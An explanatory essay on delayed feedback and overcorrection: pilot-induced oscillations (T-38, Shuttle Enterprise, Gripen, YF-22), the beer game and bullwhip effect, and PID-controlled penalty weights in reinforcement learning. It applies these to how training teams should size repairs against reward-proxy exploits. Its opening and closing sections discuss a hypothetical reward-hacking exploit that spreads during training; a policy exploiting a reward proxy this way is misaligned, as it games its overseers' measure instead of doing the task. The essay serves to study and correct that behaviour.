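The invented exploit that doubles every 50 updates shows how such a forecast helps. Suppose the exploit now appears in 2% of outputs and repairs take 36 updates to work. The team made a repair 20 updates ago and expects it to remove 2 percentage points at once when it takes effect, 16 updates from now. The share will have grown to 2.5% by then, so the repair will leave 0.5%, which will grow to about 0.66% by the time a repair made now can take effect. Without a record of the earlier repair, the team would expect 3.3% and make the new repair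 five times too strong.

If the first repair removes only 1.5 points instead of 2, a quarter less than expected, about 1.3% will remain, twice the forecast. The team will also have trouble finding the cause. The repair may have been weaker or slower than expected, or the policy may have switched to a variant of the exploit, and at first each would only show up as a share above the forecast. The cause matters because a slow repair only needs more time, while a new variant needs a new repair.

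The original predictor is unsuitable because this kind of exploit grows by itself, so the team should restart its forecast from each new inspection. Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest that a team with a rough model should also correct cautiously. Aggressive corrections help only when the forecast is good, and it probably isn't good for a kind of exploit the team has never repaired before.

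## Pilots who destabilize the aircraft they are correcting

The bather corrects errors by a fixed rule, but people change how strongly they react, especially under pressure. Pilots provide the best evidence of how this affects a loop with a delay, because test aircraft record both the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's response. A *pilot-induced oscillation* is a sustained or uncontrollable oscillation that results from the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. When the nose rises, the pilot pushes the stick forward, which would be the right correction if it took effect at once. But the aircraft responds late, so the pilot is still pushing after the nose has started to fall.

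The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes a severe case from 1960. The automatic stabilizer of a T-38 training jet began to oscillate slightly, so the pilot switched it off and took over. Within about one cycle the aircraft was swinging between +5 and −5 g, and the swings grew to 8 g, close to what the airframe could withstand. The swings ended when the pilot quit trying to control them.

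The council preferred the name "aircraft-pilot coupling", because "pilot-induced" suggests that the pilot is to blame. It concluded that most severe cases result from flaws in an aircraft's design, even where investigators had recorded pilot error.

### The crossover model

Pilots adapt to the aircraft they fly. Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995), in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory*, describe an experiment in which a person had to keep a simulated aircraft's roll angle on a moving target. The rate of roll built up gradually after each movement of the stick. The operator cancelled this lag by responding to the error's rate of change as well as its size, as derivative action does, but could not cancel the delay. Near the crossover frequency, pilot and aircraft together then behave like

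ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

This is the *crossover model*, which Duane McRuer helped to establish and which engineers now use throughout the study of manual control. Here ω is the frequency of the error and j is the square root of −1. The crossover frequency ω_c measures how strongly the pilot corrects, after allowing for the sensitivity of the controls. The effective delay τ combines the pilot's reaction time with the small lags of muscles, stick, computers and actuators. Dividing by jω means that corrections add up over time, so this is the shower equation with k = ω_c, and it has the same stability limit:

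ω_c·τ < π/2

ω_c must stay below 5.2 radians per second with an effective delay of 0.3 seconds, and below 3.1 with a delay of 0.5 seconds. At these limits, one oscillation takes 1.2 seconds and 2 seconds, respectively.

Pilots fly fairly close to this limit when a task takes their full attention. Klyde and colleagues put pilots' typical phase margin at 20 to 40 degrees. In the crossover model, this corresponds to ω_c·τ between 0.87 and 1.22, so a pilot who corrects 30% to 80% more strongly reaches the limit. By comparison, with Skogestad and Grimholt's setting for a fast industrial loop, the strength of correction could triple before reaching the limit.

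Most flying doesn't need such strong corrections. According to the National Research Council, pilots usually make practised movements for each manoeuvre and watch the result. But aerial refuelling, close formation flying and landing on an exact spot require the pilot to correct small errors continuously and quickly. An aircraft can therefore behave well for a long time before a demanding task or a sudden upset raises the pilot's gain enough to destabilize it.

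Recognizing the oscillation does not necessarily help a pilot stop it. Klyde and colleagues report that people can learn to reproduce a regular wave of up to about three cycles per second with no lag. A pilot who follows the oscillation this way removes their reaction time from the loop. But the aircraft's lags can still delay the response by half a cycle, usually at a slightly higher frequency, in which case the oscillation continues.

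### When the controls reach full speed

The control surfaces, such as the elevators on the tail, can move only so fast. If the pilot's command changes faster than that, the surface moves at full speed until it meets the command and only then reverses. This is called *rate limiting*. Suppose the command is A·sin(ωt) and the surface's maximum speed is V. Once the surface is moving at full speed all the time, it trails the command by a phase lag of

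arccos(πV / (2Aω))

The table shows this formula's results for a surface that can move at up to 40 degrees per second and otherwise follows commands perfectly. The pilot moves the stick back and forth at 5 radians per second.

| Commanded swing, each way | Actual swing, each way | Added phase lag | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5° | None | None |
| 15° | 12.6° | 33° | 0.12 s |
| 20° | 12.6° | 51° | 0.18 s |
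| 30° | 12.6° | 65° | 0.23 s |

Commands of up to 8 degrees cause no extra lag. Doubling the command from 15 to 30 degrees doesn't move the surface any further, but it nearly doubles the delay.

Rate limiting also has a calming effect, because a surface that moves less than commanded corrects less. To see which effect wins, suppose that τ is 0.3 seconds and ω_c is 4 radians per second. Their product is 1.2, so the loop is stable for small errors. Let V be 20 degrees per second, and let each degree of deflection turn the aircraft by one degree per second. In a steady oscillation at full speed, the error is zero at the moment when the deflection reaches its peak, D. The pilot is still responding to the error τ seconds earlier, whose size was Dτ − Vτ²/2. The surface reverses when it meets the pilot's command, so

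D = ω_c·(Dτ − Vτ²/2)

With these numbers, D = 1.2D − 3.6, which gives D = 18 degrees. Swings smaller than this die out, and larger ones grow. The equation has a positive solution whenever ω_c·τ is above 1, so a loop with ω_c·τ between 1 and 1.57 is safe for small corrections but can become unstable after a large one.

The pilot may have no warning of this. In some older aircraft, the stick resisted further movement when the hydraulics reached their maximum speed. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers send the pilot's commands to the actuators electronically. The National Research Council points out that the stick then gives no direct sign of rate limiting. A pilot who gets too little response may well move the stick further, which adds more delay.

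### The Enterprise, the Gripen and the YF-22

In October 1977 the Enterprise, a prototype of the Space Shuttle, glided to its fifth landing, its first on a concrete runway. The first four had been on a dry lakebed and had gone well, according to *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984). Klyde and colleagues report that the Enterprise approached about 30 miles per hour too fast, and that the pilot used the speed brake and lowered the nose to reach the intended touchdown point. The pilot therefore had to act both quickly and precisely.

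NASA's *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation experienced on the approach and landing* reports that, near the ground, the pilot moved the hand controller back and forth across a 20-degree range at a frequency of 3 to 3.5 radians per second. The pitch control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow, a problem called rate limiting. The same surfaces also controlled roll, so the rate limiting caused an oscillation in roll too, though the Shuttle Enterprise landed safely. In the crossover model, oscillation at this frequency implies a total delay of about half a second. The Shuttle's own delay was about 0.2 seconds, which leaves about 0.3 seconds for the pilot's reaction and the rate limiting.

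The first prototype of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed while landing in February 1989, and the same pilot lost a second Gripen at an air display in Stockholm in August 1993. By then he had flown more than 4,000 hours in military aircraft and about 50 displays in the Gripen. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation board (SHK), describes the second crash. As he came out of a slow, tight turn, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings, then reversed it. The aircraft still rolled about 20 degrees too far. When he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly and he pushed it down. After two swings in roll and pitch, he pulled the stick back, and the nose rose so far that he ejected. He was unhurt. The aircraft fell on an island in the middle of the city, and about 15 people reported injuries, mostly minor.

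SHK attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. FlightGlobal reports that extreme stick movements, combined with the limited speed of the control surfaces, had delayed the aircraft's response. The Gripen is unstable without its computers, so it needs constant correction. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two engineers at its manufacturer, Saab, write that its control system typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees. By the formula above, a command that changes at 2.2 times the surface's maximum speed adds 45 degrees of lag.

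The National Research Council classifies the 1993 crash as non-oscillatory, although others list it among pilot-induced oscillations. Either label seems defensible, because the aircraft swung only twice before it was lost. A regular oscillation may not have time to develop before an unstable plant leaves the range in which its controller can recover it.

The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed in April 1992 after the pilot broke off a landing approach and applied full power. Klyde and colleagues attribute the upset to a combination of the pilot's inputs, the retraction of the landing gear and a change of mode in the control system. The aircraft therefore responded differently to the stick while the pilot was trying to correct its motion close to the ground. Rate limiting added delay, as it did in almost all the severe cases for which they collected flight records. The aircraft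 hit the runway with its landing gear up, and the pilot survived.

Sudden changes in how an aircraft responds are dangerous because pilots need time to adapt. They may need anything from one or two reaction times to many seconds, and until they adapt, they keep correcting in the way that suited the old response. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* (McRuer, 1995) lists such changes among the main causes of severe oscillations, along with excessive lag and controls that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

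### The same delay in an easy and a hard landing

After the Enterprise's landing, NASA engineers tested the effect of delay by adding known delays to the controls of an F-8, a fighter converted to fly-by-wire, and having pilots rate how well it handled. Powers compares an easy landing with a hard one. In the easy landing, the pilot flew straight in and could touch down anywhere on a runway 4,600 metres long and 90 metres wide. In the hard landing, the pilot approached in line with the runway's edge, began moving to the centre at a height of 30 metres, and had to touch down at a marked point.

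With a delay of about 0.2 seconds, like the Shuttle's, the ratings depended heavily on the task. The hard landing was rated worse than the easier one, with formation flying in between. So the delay that pilots can tolerate depends on how quickly and precisely they have to correct. These were real landings in a single-seat aircraft, the F-8, so the results are more convincing than a simulation's, but the experiment was also risky. Klyde and colleagues list a severe oscillation of the aircraft in April 1978, which began when its tail struck the runway.

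Ground simulators had largely failed to reveal the problem. Pilots landing the Shuttle in one of NASA's best moving simulators noticed hardly any tendency to oscillate, but they noticed it often in an aircraft that imitated the Shuttle's response in flight. Results from the simulator and the aircraft agreed much better when the task was tight formation flying. Even in the air, normal landings became easy with practice, so in later tests the researchers added a late sideways move and a gust just above the runway. Powers concluded that no simulation, however realistic, creates the same sense of urgency as flight.

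### How far people can predict

People can reduce the effect of a delay by anticipating, as a Smith predictor does. *A negative group delay model for feedback-delayed manual tracking* (Voss and Stepp, 2016) analyses an experiment in which ten people used a stylus to keep a marker on an irregularly moving target. The marker showed where the stylus had been a fixed time earlier, so they had to keep the stylus ahead of the target by the whole delay. The table gives the averages.

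| Delay | Stylus | Marker on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 29 ms behind the target | 49 ms behind |
| 200 ms | 84 ms ahead | 116 ms behind |
| 400 ms | 140 ms ahead | 260 ms behind |
| 600 ms or more | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

People compensated for 42% of the 200-millisecond delay and 35% of the 400-millisecond delay. They looked less far ahead when the delay was shorter, even though they had shown they could look further.

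Voss and Stepp explain this with a model that makes no explicit forecast. The hand's speed depends on the target's position x, the hand's present position y and its delayed position on the screen:

τ₀·dy/dt = 2x − y − y(t − τ)

They estimated τ₀ at 78 milliseconds from the trials with the shortest delay. For slow movements the hand then leads the target by (τ − τ₀)/2, which is always less than half the delay. The model fits the longer delays reasonably well, but it does not explain why people fail somewhere between 400 and 600 milliseconds when the model keeps tracking up to a delay of about 900.

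Anticipation works much better when people know what is coming. In *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018), Suzuki, Lubashevsky and Zgonnikov had students balance a virtual stick that was hidden while it was nearly upright. When the stick could appear on either side, each person's average response time was between 0.27 and 0.44 seconds. A small tilt of this stick grows at a rate of 2 per second, so a controller with a fixed gain could stabilize it only with a delay below 0.5 seconds. When the students knew which side the stick would fall to, most responded sooner. When they could watch it all along but not yet control it, eight out of ten moved too early on average, by up to 0.38 seconds. Three of the ten improved their timing with practice.

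The response times also varied from one trial to the next, typically by a third of the average or more. A model with one fixed delay, such as the crossover model, therefore only approximates a person. It describes pilots best when they are correcting continuously and with full attention.

### Filters, easier tasks and letting go

Designers can shorten the delay in the computers and actuators, but not the pilot's reaction time. For the Shuttle, NASA therefore reduced the gain. Powers describes a filter that made the stick less sensitive as the pilot's movements approached the frequency of the oscillation, while slower movements kept their normal effect. NASA also changed the task so that pilots let the touchdown point depend on their speed instead of aiming for a fixed point on the runway, which required less rapid correction.

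Saab's remedy for the Gripen dealt with rate limiting. According to FlightGlobal, the new software had 11 filters that limited stick movements when the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. The filters also removed the lag when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. Klyde and colleagues suggest warning the pilot instead, using motors in the stick to signal when the actuators reach their limit.

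The simplest remedy is to let go of the stick, and doing so ended the T-38's oscillation. This works only if the aircraft is stable without the pilot, as most are with their automatic systems on, and is high enough to wait for the oscillation to die out. The pilot must also realize that the corrections are causing the problem. The National Research Council argues that investigators can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot usually can't work it out in time.

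The council also found that the development rules of the time neither prevented such events nor ensured that people would recognize them. Bachelder and Aponso state in *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* that there is still no reliable quantitative method for predicting how likely these events are.

### Urgent and large repairs to a proxy

People who repair a reward proxy have days rather than tenths of a second to discuss a correction, so reaction time matters less for them than the finding that urgency raises the gain. A team that finds an embarrassing exploit shortly before a release has a reason to choose a heavier penalty than it would in an ordinary week, although the correction delay is the same. This is a plausible guess, since nobody has measured the effect in training teams. If it exists, a rehearsal would probably understate it, as the Shuttle simulators did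 for pilots.

Large repairs can also be slowed by a rate limit, as an actuator's large movements are. Suppose a team can collect 1,000 human comparisons a day and needs two more days to retrain the reward model and see an effect. At 100 training updates a week, a repair that needs 1,000 comparisons takes three days, or 43 updates, and one that needs 10,000 takes 12 days, or 171 updates. The small repair is within the 72-update limit for the hypothetical exploit that doubles every 50 updates, but the large one far exceeds it. The team could avoid some of the delay by using the first 1,000 comparisons immediately instead of waiting for the full set.

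A team can also be slow to adapt, like a pilot after a change of mode. Penalties it tuned for one learning rate may be too strong after someone raises the rate.

Letting go of the controls has a less exact counterpart in correcting a proxy. If a policy swings between two opposite faults, such as answers that are too long and too short, the team can keep the proxy fixed for several correction delays and see whether the swings fade. If they do, the repairs were probably sustaining them. But if the fault is an exploit that spreads by itself, it will grow if training continues with the proxy unchanged.

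## Managers who forget what they have already ordered

Pilots have to react within a fraction of a second, so haste could explain much of their overcorrection. But people also overcorrect when they can take as long as they like to decide. The best evidence comes from a game about ordering beer, in which the delays last for weeks and players make each correction by writing a number on an order form.

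### The beer game

In the *beer distribution game*, which MIT developed in the 1960s to teach management students, four players run a supply chain. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders it from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player ships what their customer has ordered and decides how much to order from their supplier. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Orders take at least four weeks to arrive (three for the factory), and longer if the supplier has run out. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

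*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1989, analysed a version of the game in which customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on. Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors. Their 44 players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. The most unstable games were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the sample slightly overstates how well people played.

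Customer demand changed only once, but orders and stocks swung widely in all 11 games, with an average period of 21 weeks. That is about five times the minimum delay, compared with four times the delay for the shower equation at the edge of stability. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, while a simple ordering rule with the same information cost $204 in simulation.

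### Ordering the same beer several times

Sterman found that a short formula described most players' decisions well:

order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · supply line)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The *supply line* is the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. The weight α is the gain, the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account.

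The average player had an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34, while the best value for both in Sterman's simulations was 1. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of their supply line. Sterman compares a player with a β of zero to a restaurant guest who orders another dinner whenever the waiter passes, because the first has not arrived and the guest is still hungry.

The table shows how many cases a player orders on top of normal demand at different values of β. The player is 12 cases short, waits four weeks for deliveries and tries to close the whole gap every week (α = 1).

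| Week | β = 1 | β = 0.34 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.9 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Total before the first delivery | 12 | 28.6 | 48 |

A lower gain reduces over-ordering. With the average values of both weights and a supplier who never runs out, the player would order about 14 extra cases before cutting back, which is only two more than needed.

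For a player who ignores the supply line completely, the formula for corrections made in steps gives an exact limit on α of 0.445 with a four-week delivery time and 0.618 with the factory's three weeks. If the player counts the whole supply line, the limit rises to 2, the same as with no delay. A Smith predictor achieves the same result by calculation.

In Sterman's "Grizzly" team, the factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, just beyond the limit. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. The factory player in the "Suds" team, by contrast, had an α of 0.35 and counted the whole supply line. When the distributor's orders rose to 50 cases a week, the factory's rose by less than the distributor's.

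After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had been buying. Most drew purchases rising to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then falling. They blamed fickle customers for swings they had produced themselves, and some refused to believe the true figures.

### The bullwhip effect

When a manager orders two cases too many, the supplier mistakes the excess for real demand and may add an error of their own. The *bullwhip effect* is the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, with the variation growing further up the supply chain. In Sterman's games, the variance of weekly orders was 1.6 for customers, 13 for retailers, 23 for wholesalers, 45 for distributors and 72 for factories.

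The effect also occurs in industry. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, mention Procter & Gamble, whose distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain. They argue that perfectly rational companies would produce a bullwhip effect too, for four reasons:

- **Forecasting.** A jump in sales suggests higher sales in future, so a retailer replaces what it sold and also raises its stock.
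- **Rationing.** Buyers who expect a shortage inflate their orders to get a larger share of what there is.
- **Batching.** If each order has a fixed cost, buyers order rarely and in large amounts.
- **Price changes.** Buyers stock up during a discount and then order little for a while.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate how much variation forecasting adds. Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks and aims to have L weeks' worth of it in stock or on order, where L is the delivery time. Each week, the latest demand enters the average and the oldest drops out. The forecast therefore changes by 1/p times the difference between them, and the target changes by L/p times that difference. The retailer orders enough to replace the latest week's sales and reach the new target:

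order = (1 + L/p) · (latest demand) − (L/p) · (demand p weeks earlier)

If demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For a delivery time of four weeks and an average over ten weeks, the ratio is 2.12, so the variance more than doubles at a single link of the chain. The ratio is a lower bound if the retailer also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecast errors. The model unrealistically allows the retailer to return surplus stock for free, but simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference. The retailer counts every case on order, so the bullwhip effect can occur even when nobody forgets the supply line.

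### Is it a mistake or a sensible reaction?

Lee and colleagues agree that beer game players tend to disregard what they have ordered. But they suggest the bullwhip effect in the game may also be rational, because players who know nothing about future demand have good reason to treat a surge in orders as information about it. This explanation can't apply if the players know what demand will be, because they then have no reason to order more or less than their own customer does.

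In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told 44 students playing a supply-chain game that customers would buy between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. The game also gave them no reason to ration, batch or wait for discounts. At 27 of the 33 links between a player and their supplier, the supplier's orders still varied more than the player's. The average player ordered 0.24 fewer cases for each extra case in stock, but only 0.03 fewer for each extra case already on order. All 44 players gave less weight to cases on order than to cases in stock.

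In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues made the game easier still. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, all players knew this, and there was no time limit. The game began with no stock and no unfilled orders, so a team that always ordered four cases would have had no costs. None of the ten teams came close. The median team cost was $9,151, and one factory ordered 500 cases in a single week. The median player had an α of 0.47 and a β of 0.08.

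Some players said afterwards that they had expected their teammates to make mistakes and wanted some stock as protection. Before anything around them had changed, 72% of the players ordered something other than four cases, and most of those ordered more. Wanting a buffer is reasonable, but the supplier has no stock either, so the extra order causes a shortage, which players who neglect their supply lines then turn into large swings.

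Distrust of teammates doesn't explain the neglect itself. When Croson and colleagues explained the best rule to the players and replaced their teammates with programs that followed it, nine of 40 players ordered four cases every week. The others had a median β of only 0.14. People also make this mistake when they play alone. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which each person made the investment decisions for a small simulated economy, and most produced large cycles.

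These experiments show that the neglect is a real error and is enough to cause a bullwhip effect, but not that it causes most of the effect in industry, where the four rational reasons all apply. Sterman doesn't believe that individual managers forget what they have on order. He suspects that the problem arises where many competitors share a supply line and none of them sees all of it. In commercial construction, for example, a developer may know about a shortage of offices but not about all the offices that others are planning.

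### What reduces the swings

Croson and colleagues also tried two changes with all-human teams. In one version they explained the best ordering rule to everyone, and in another they gave each player 12 cases of stock at the start.

| Version | Typical spread of orders (median standard deviation) | Median α | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Best rule explained | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
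| Extra stock | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Both changes made orders much steadier, but neither made a statistically significant difference to β. The players seem to have become calmer without getting better at counting what they had ordered. The evidence for the drop in α is also weak, but the drop, if real, would be large enough to matter. In a simulation, lowering only α, from 0.47 to 0.28, reduced the factory's first peak in orders from 16 cases to 10. Holding the extra stock cost money, but the median team cost still fell to $1,890.

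Experience helps in a similar way. Croson and Donohue repeated their first experiment informally with logistics managers, many of whom already knew the game. The variance grew less from link to link than it had with students, but 15 of the 16 managers still gave the supply line too little weight.

When Croson and Donohue showed every player a chart of all four players' stocks, the variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but only 6% for retailers. Distributors and factories apparently benefited more because they are far from the customer and the chart let them see large orders coming. Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players still neglected the orders they had already placed. Displaying the supply line is probably not enough to prevent this either, because the players with a median β of 0.08 had access to information about their outstanding orders.

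A shorter delivery time reduces the effect even if people's habits stay the same. In the formula of Chen and colleagues, cutting the delivery time from four weeks to two lowers the ratio from 2.12 to 1.48. In Croson and Donohue's first experiment, distributors' orders had 2.1 times the variance of wholesalers', while factories' orders had only 1.5 times the variance of distributors'. Croson and Donohue suggest that the factory's shorter and more reliable delivery time may be the reason.

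### Language models play the game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the beer game, with a copy of the same model in each of the four roles, and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students. Older models without extended reasoning incurred roughly twice the students' costs. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with the reasoning model GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B.

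Over 30 games with identical demand, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst game. The retailer's orders for a given week varied little from game to game, but the distributor's and the factory's varied much more. Orders also varied more between games in later weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth in unpredictability the *agent bullwhip*.

Random variation in the models' answers doesn't seem to be the main cause, because taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers per decision didn't help. The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, including overreacting to shortages and neglecting beer already on order. The models therefore repeat the human error, but the comparison with students measured costs, so it doesn't show whether models or students neglect the supply line more. GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B are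 small models, and stronger ones may do better.

The remedies were similar too. Telling the models how much beer was on order helped little and often made the swings worse. A fixed budget, which prevents very large orders, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain improved reliability the most.

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people in such experiments. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested models without extended reasoning on nine classic studies of business decisions, including Croson and Donohue's. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of people's answers. This is a serious weakness in supply chain research because a single extreme order can disrupt the rest of the chain.

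### A supply line of repairs

A team that repairs a reward proxy could make the same mistake. Suppose a policy's answers are 60 words too long, the team reviews them every week, and a penalty on length takes three weeks to show any effect. The team adds a penalty meant to remove 60 words in the first week, but the answers are still 60 words too long in the second and third weeks. If the team ignores the penalties it has already added, it adds the same one in each of those weeks, and the answers end up 120 words too short. A team with the average player's β of 0.34 adds penalties worth 60, 40 and 26 words over the three weeks, and its answers end up 66 words too short.

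Even if the exploit has no opposite, the extra penalties can have side effects, and the team won't know which of the three repairs worked.

The supply line of repairs would include human comparisons the team has requested but not received, comparisons waiting for the next version of the reward model, and penalties in force that the policy has not fully adapted to. For each repair, the team would need to note which fault it addresses, how much of that fault it should remove, and by which training update. On a large project, the supply line may also be split between groups, as among Sterman's property developers. One group might collect more comparisons while another adds a penalty and a third rewrites the raters' instructions, all in response to the same complaint.

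People may ignore such a list, so it would be safer to require anyone who proposes a penalty to base it on the measured fault minus the expected effect of the repairs already under way.

Every case of beer that a player orders arrives eventually, but a repair may fail. If a team's earlier repairs achieved 70% of their intended effect on average, the right β is about 0.7 rather than 1. Once a repair is clearly overdue, its weight should fall towards zero. A second penalty is therefore not always a mistake, especially against an exploit that grows while the team waits.

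There is no direct evidence that training teams neglect their outstanding repairs, so this remains a hypothesis. Sterman's method could test it by estimating how much weight a team gives to the measured fault and to the repairs already under way when it decides the size of each new repair. A researcher would need records of all three. But Sterman had more than 30 weekly orders from each player, and few teams are likely to make that many comparable repairs in one training run.

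## Penalties as controllers: strength against delay

Few training teams make enough comparable repairs for anyone to estimate the gain of those repairs, but AI training also includes penalties that are adjusted automatically by a written rule. Their gain is a number in a program that can log every measurement and correction, so they are a good place to look for delay-induced swings.

### A penalty weight that rises and falls

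Suppose a developer wants a simulated robot to earn as much reward as possible while touching hazards at most 25 times per episode. If the penalty for each touch is too small, the robot ignores it, and if it is too large, the robot hardly moves. The usual solution is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below:

new weight = old weight + K_I · (cost − limit)

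The weight can't fall below zero, and the constant K_I sets how fast it changes. The policy trains on its reward minus the weight times the cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the weight as a learned price for violating the limit.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that this rule is integral control, because the weight is a running total of past excess cost. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. It is therefore at its peak when the cost gets back to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below. The weight then falls until the cost rises back to the limit, and by then the penalty is too light. In a training run with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the weight oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) apart.

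Stooke and colleagues also showed why a proportional term should help, building on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988. For a policy with a single parameter x, whose excess cost g has slope g′, the integral rule gives

d²x/dt² + A·(dx/dt) + K_I·g·g′ = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. K_I sets the stiffness of the spring, and A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, is the friction. If the penalty also includes K_P times the current excess, the friction becomes A + K_P·(g′)². The added term is never negative, so a proportional term can only damp the swings in this model, which has no delay.

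### Damping the swings

Adding a derivative term as well turns the rule into PID control of the penalty weight. The derivative term responds only to rises in the cost, so it resists increases without slowing decreases.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move among hazards. With integral action alone, the cost in most tasks either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and, in all four tasks compared, reduced the total violation over a wide range of K_I. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The cost estimates were noisy, so the researchers smoothed them and measured the rise in cost over 15 rounds of training instead of one.

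Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, which seems to contradict the theory that a higher gain destabilizes a delayed loop. This is probably because there was hardly any delay. The program updated the weight in every round using that round's cost, so a higher gain acted like a stiffer spring and made the oscillations smaller. But at high K_I the weight swung between extremes in response to noise, and the robots earned less reward. A proportional term kept the cost under control with a much steadier weight.

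Later evidence on PID penalties is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID penalties and the plain rule, even after much tuning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillations with PID control, so they replaced the sum of past excesses with an average that gives older ones less weight. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PID control often fails to beat the plain rule in practice.

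*LOCU* (2026) tested PID penalties on a task with several cost limits, and only a narrow range of gains kept the costs fairly steady near those limits. That is a bad sign for proxy correction, where a team usually faces many exploits and penalizing one can change how often the policy uses another.

The gain also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten reduces the influence of a given penalty weight to a tenth. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by comparing how strongly the reward and the cost each affect the policy's parameters. With that correction, training went almost the same way across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

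### Controllers inside language-model training

Language-model training uses such controllers too. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) controls *entropy*, a measure of how varied a model's word choices are. The model stops exploring if entropy falls too low, and its output becomes noisy if entropy rises too high. Training on correct answers lowers entropy and training on wrong ones raises it, so a proportional-integral controller shifts weight between correct and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues prove that proportional action is enough if the model trains on its own latest answers. If the answers come from an older version of the model, proportional action leaves a permanent error that only an integral term removes.

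*Pixelis* (2026) uses a PID controller to adjust the penalty that keeps a policy's drift within a chosen range. The controller caps the sum of past errors to prevent windup, and it smooths its measurements. The researchers chose gains that kept overshoot below 10%.

Both controllers regulate a quantity that the program can calculate exactly at every update. Nobody can calculate the exploit rate this way, because someone first has to notice the exploit and describe it.

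### Updates that spiral outward

A plain penalty rule can be unstable even if measurements arrive at once. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove this for a *bilinear game*. In its simplest form, one player adjusts x to increase σxy and the other adjusts y to decrease it, where σ is a constant. In penalty training, the policy and the penalty weight take the roles of the two players. If both take steps of size α at the same moment, then

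new x = x + ασ·y and new y = y − ασ·x

Squaring both and adding them gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + α²σ²)·(x² + y²)

The solution of the game is x = y = 0. Each step multiplies the players' distance from it by √(1 + α²σ²), which is above 1 for any step size, so they spiral outward. With ασ = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. This happens because of a small delay, as each player responds to where the other was before the step. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues point out in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) that the distance stays bounded if the players take turns instead.

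An *optimistic* update compensates by extrapolating one step ahead. If g is the latest gradient and h the one before, the player moves in proportion to 2g − h, which is g plus its latest change. Over many steps, these changes add up to the latest gradient, so an optimistic penalty weight is a proportional-integral controller with equal gains.

Li and colleagues prove that optimistic updates bring the final policy to the best one that stays within the limits, provided the policy can represent any distribution over answers. For a neural network, the proof needs further assumptions and guarantees only that the final policy ends up near the best one. Plain updates usually come with a guarantee only for the average of all the policies in a run, which is of little use to a developer who releases the last one.

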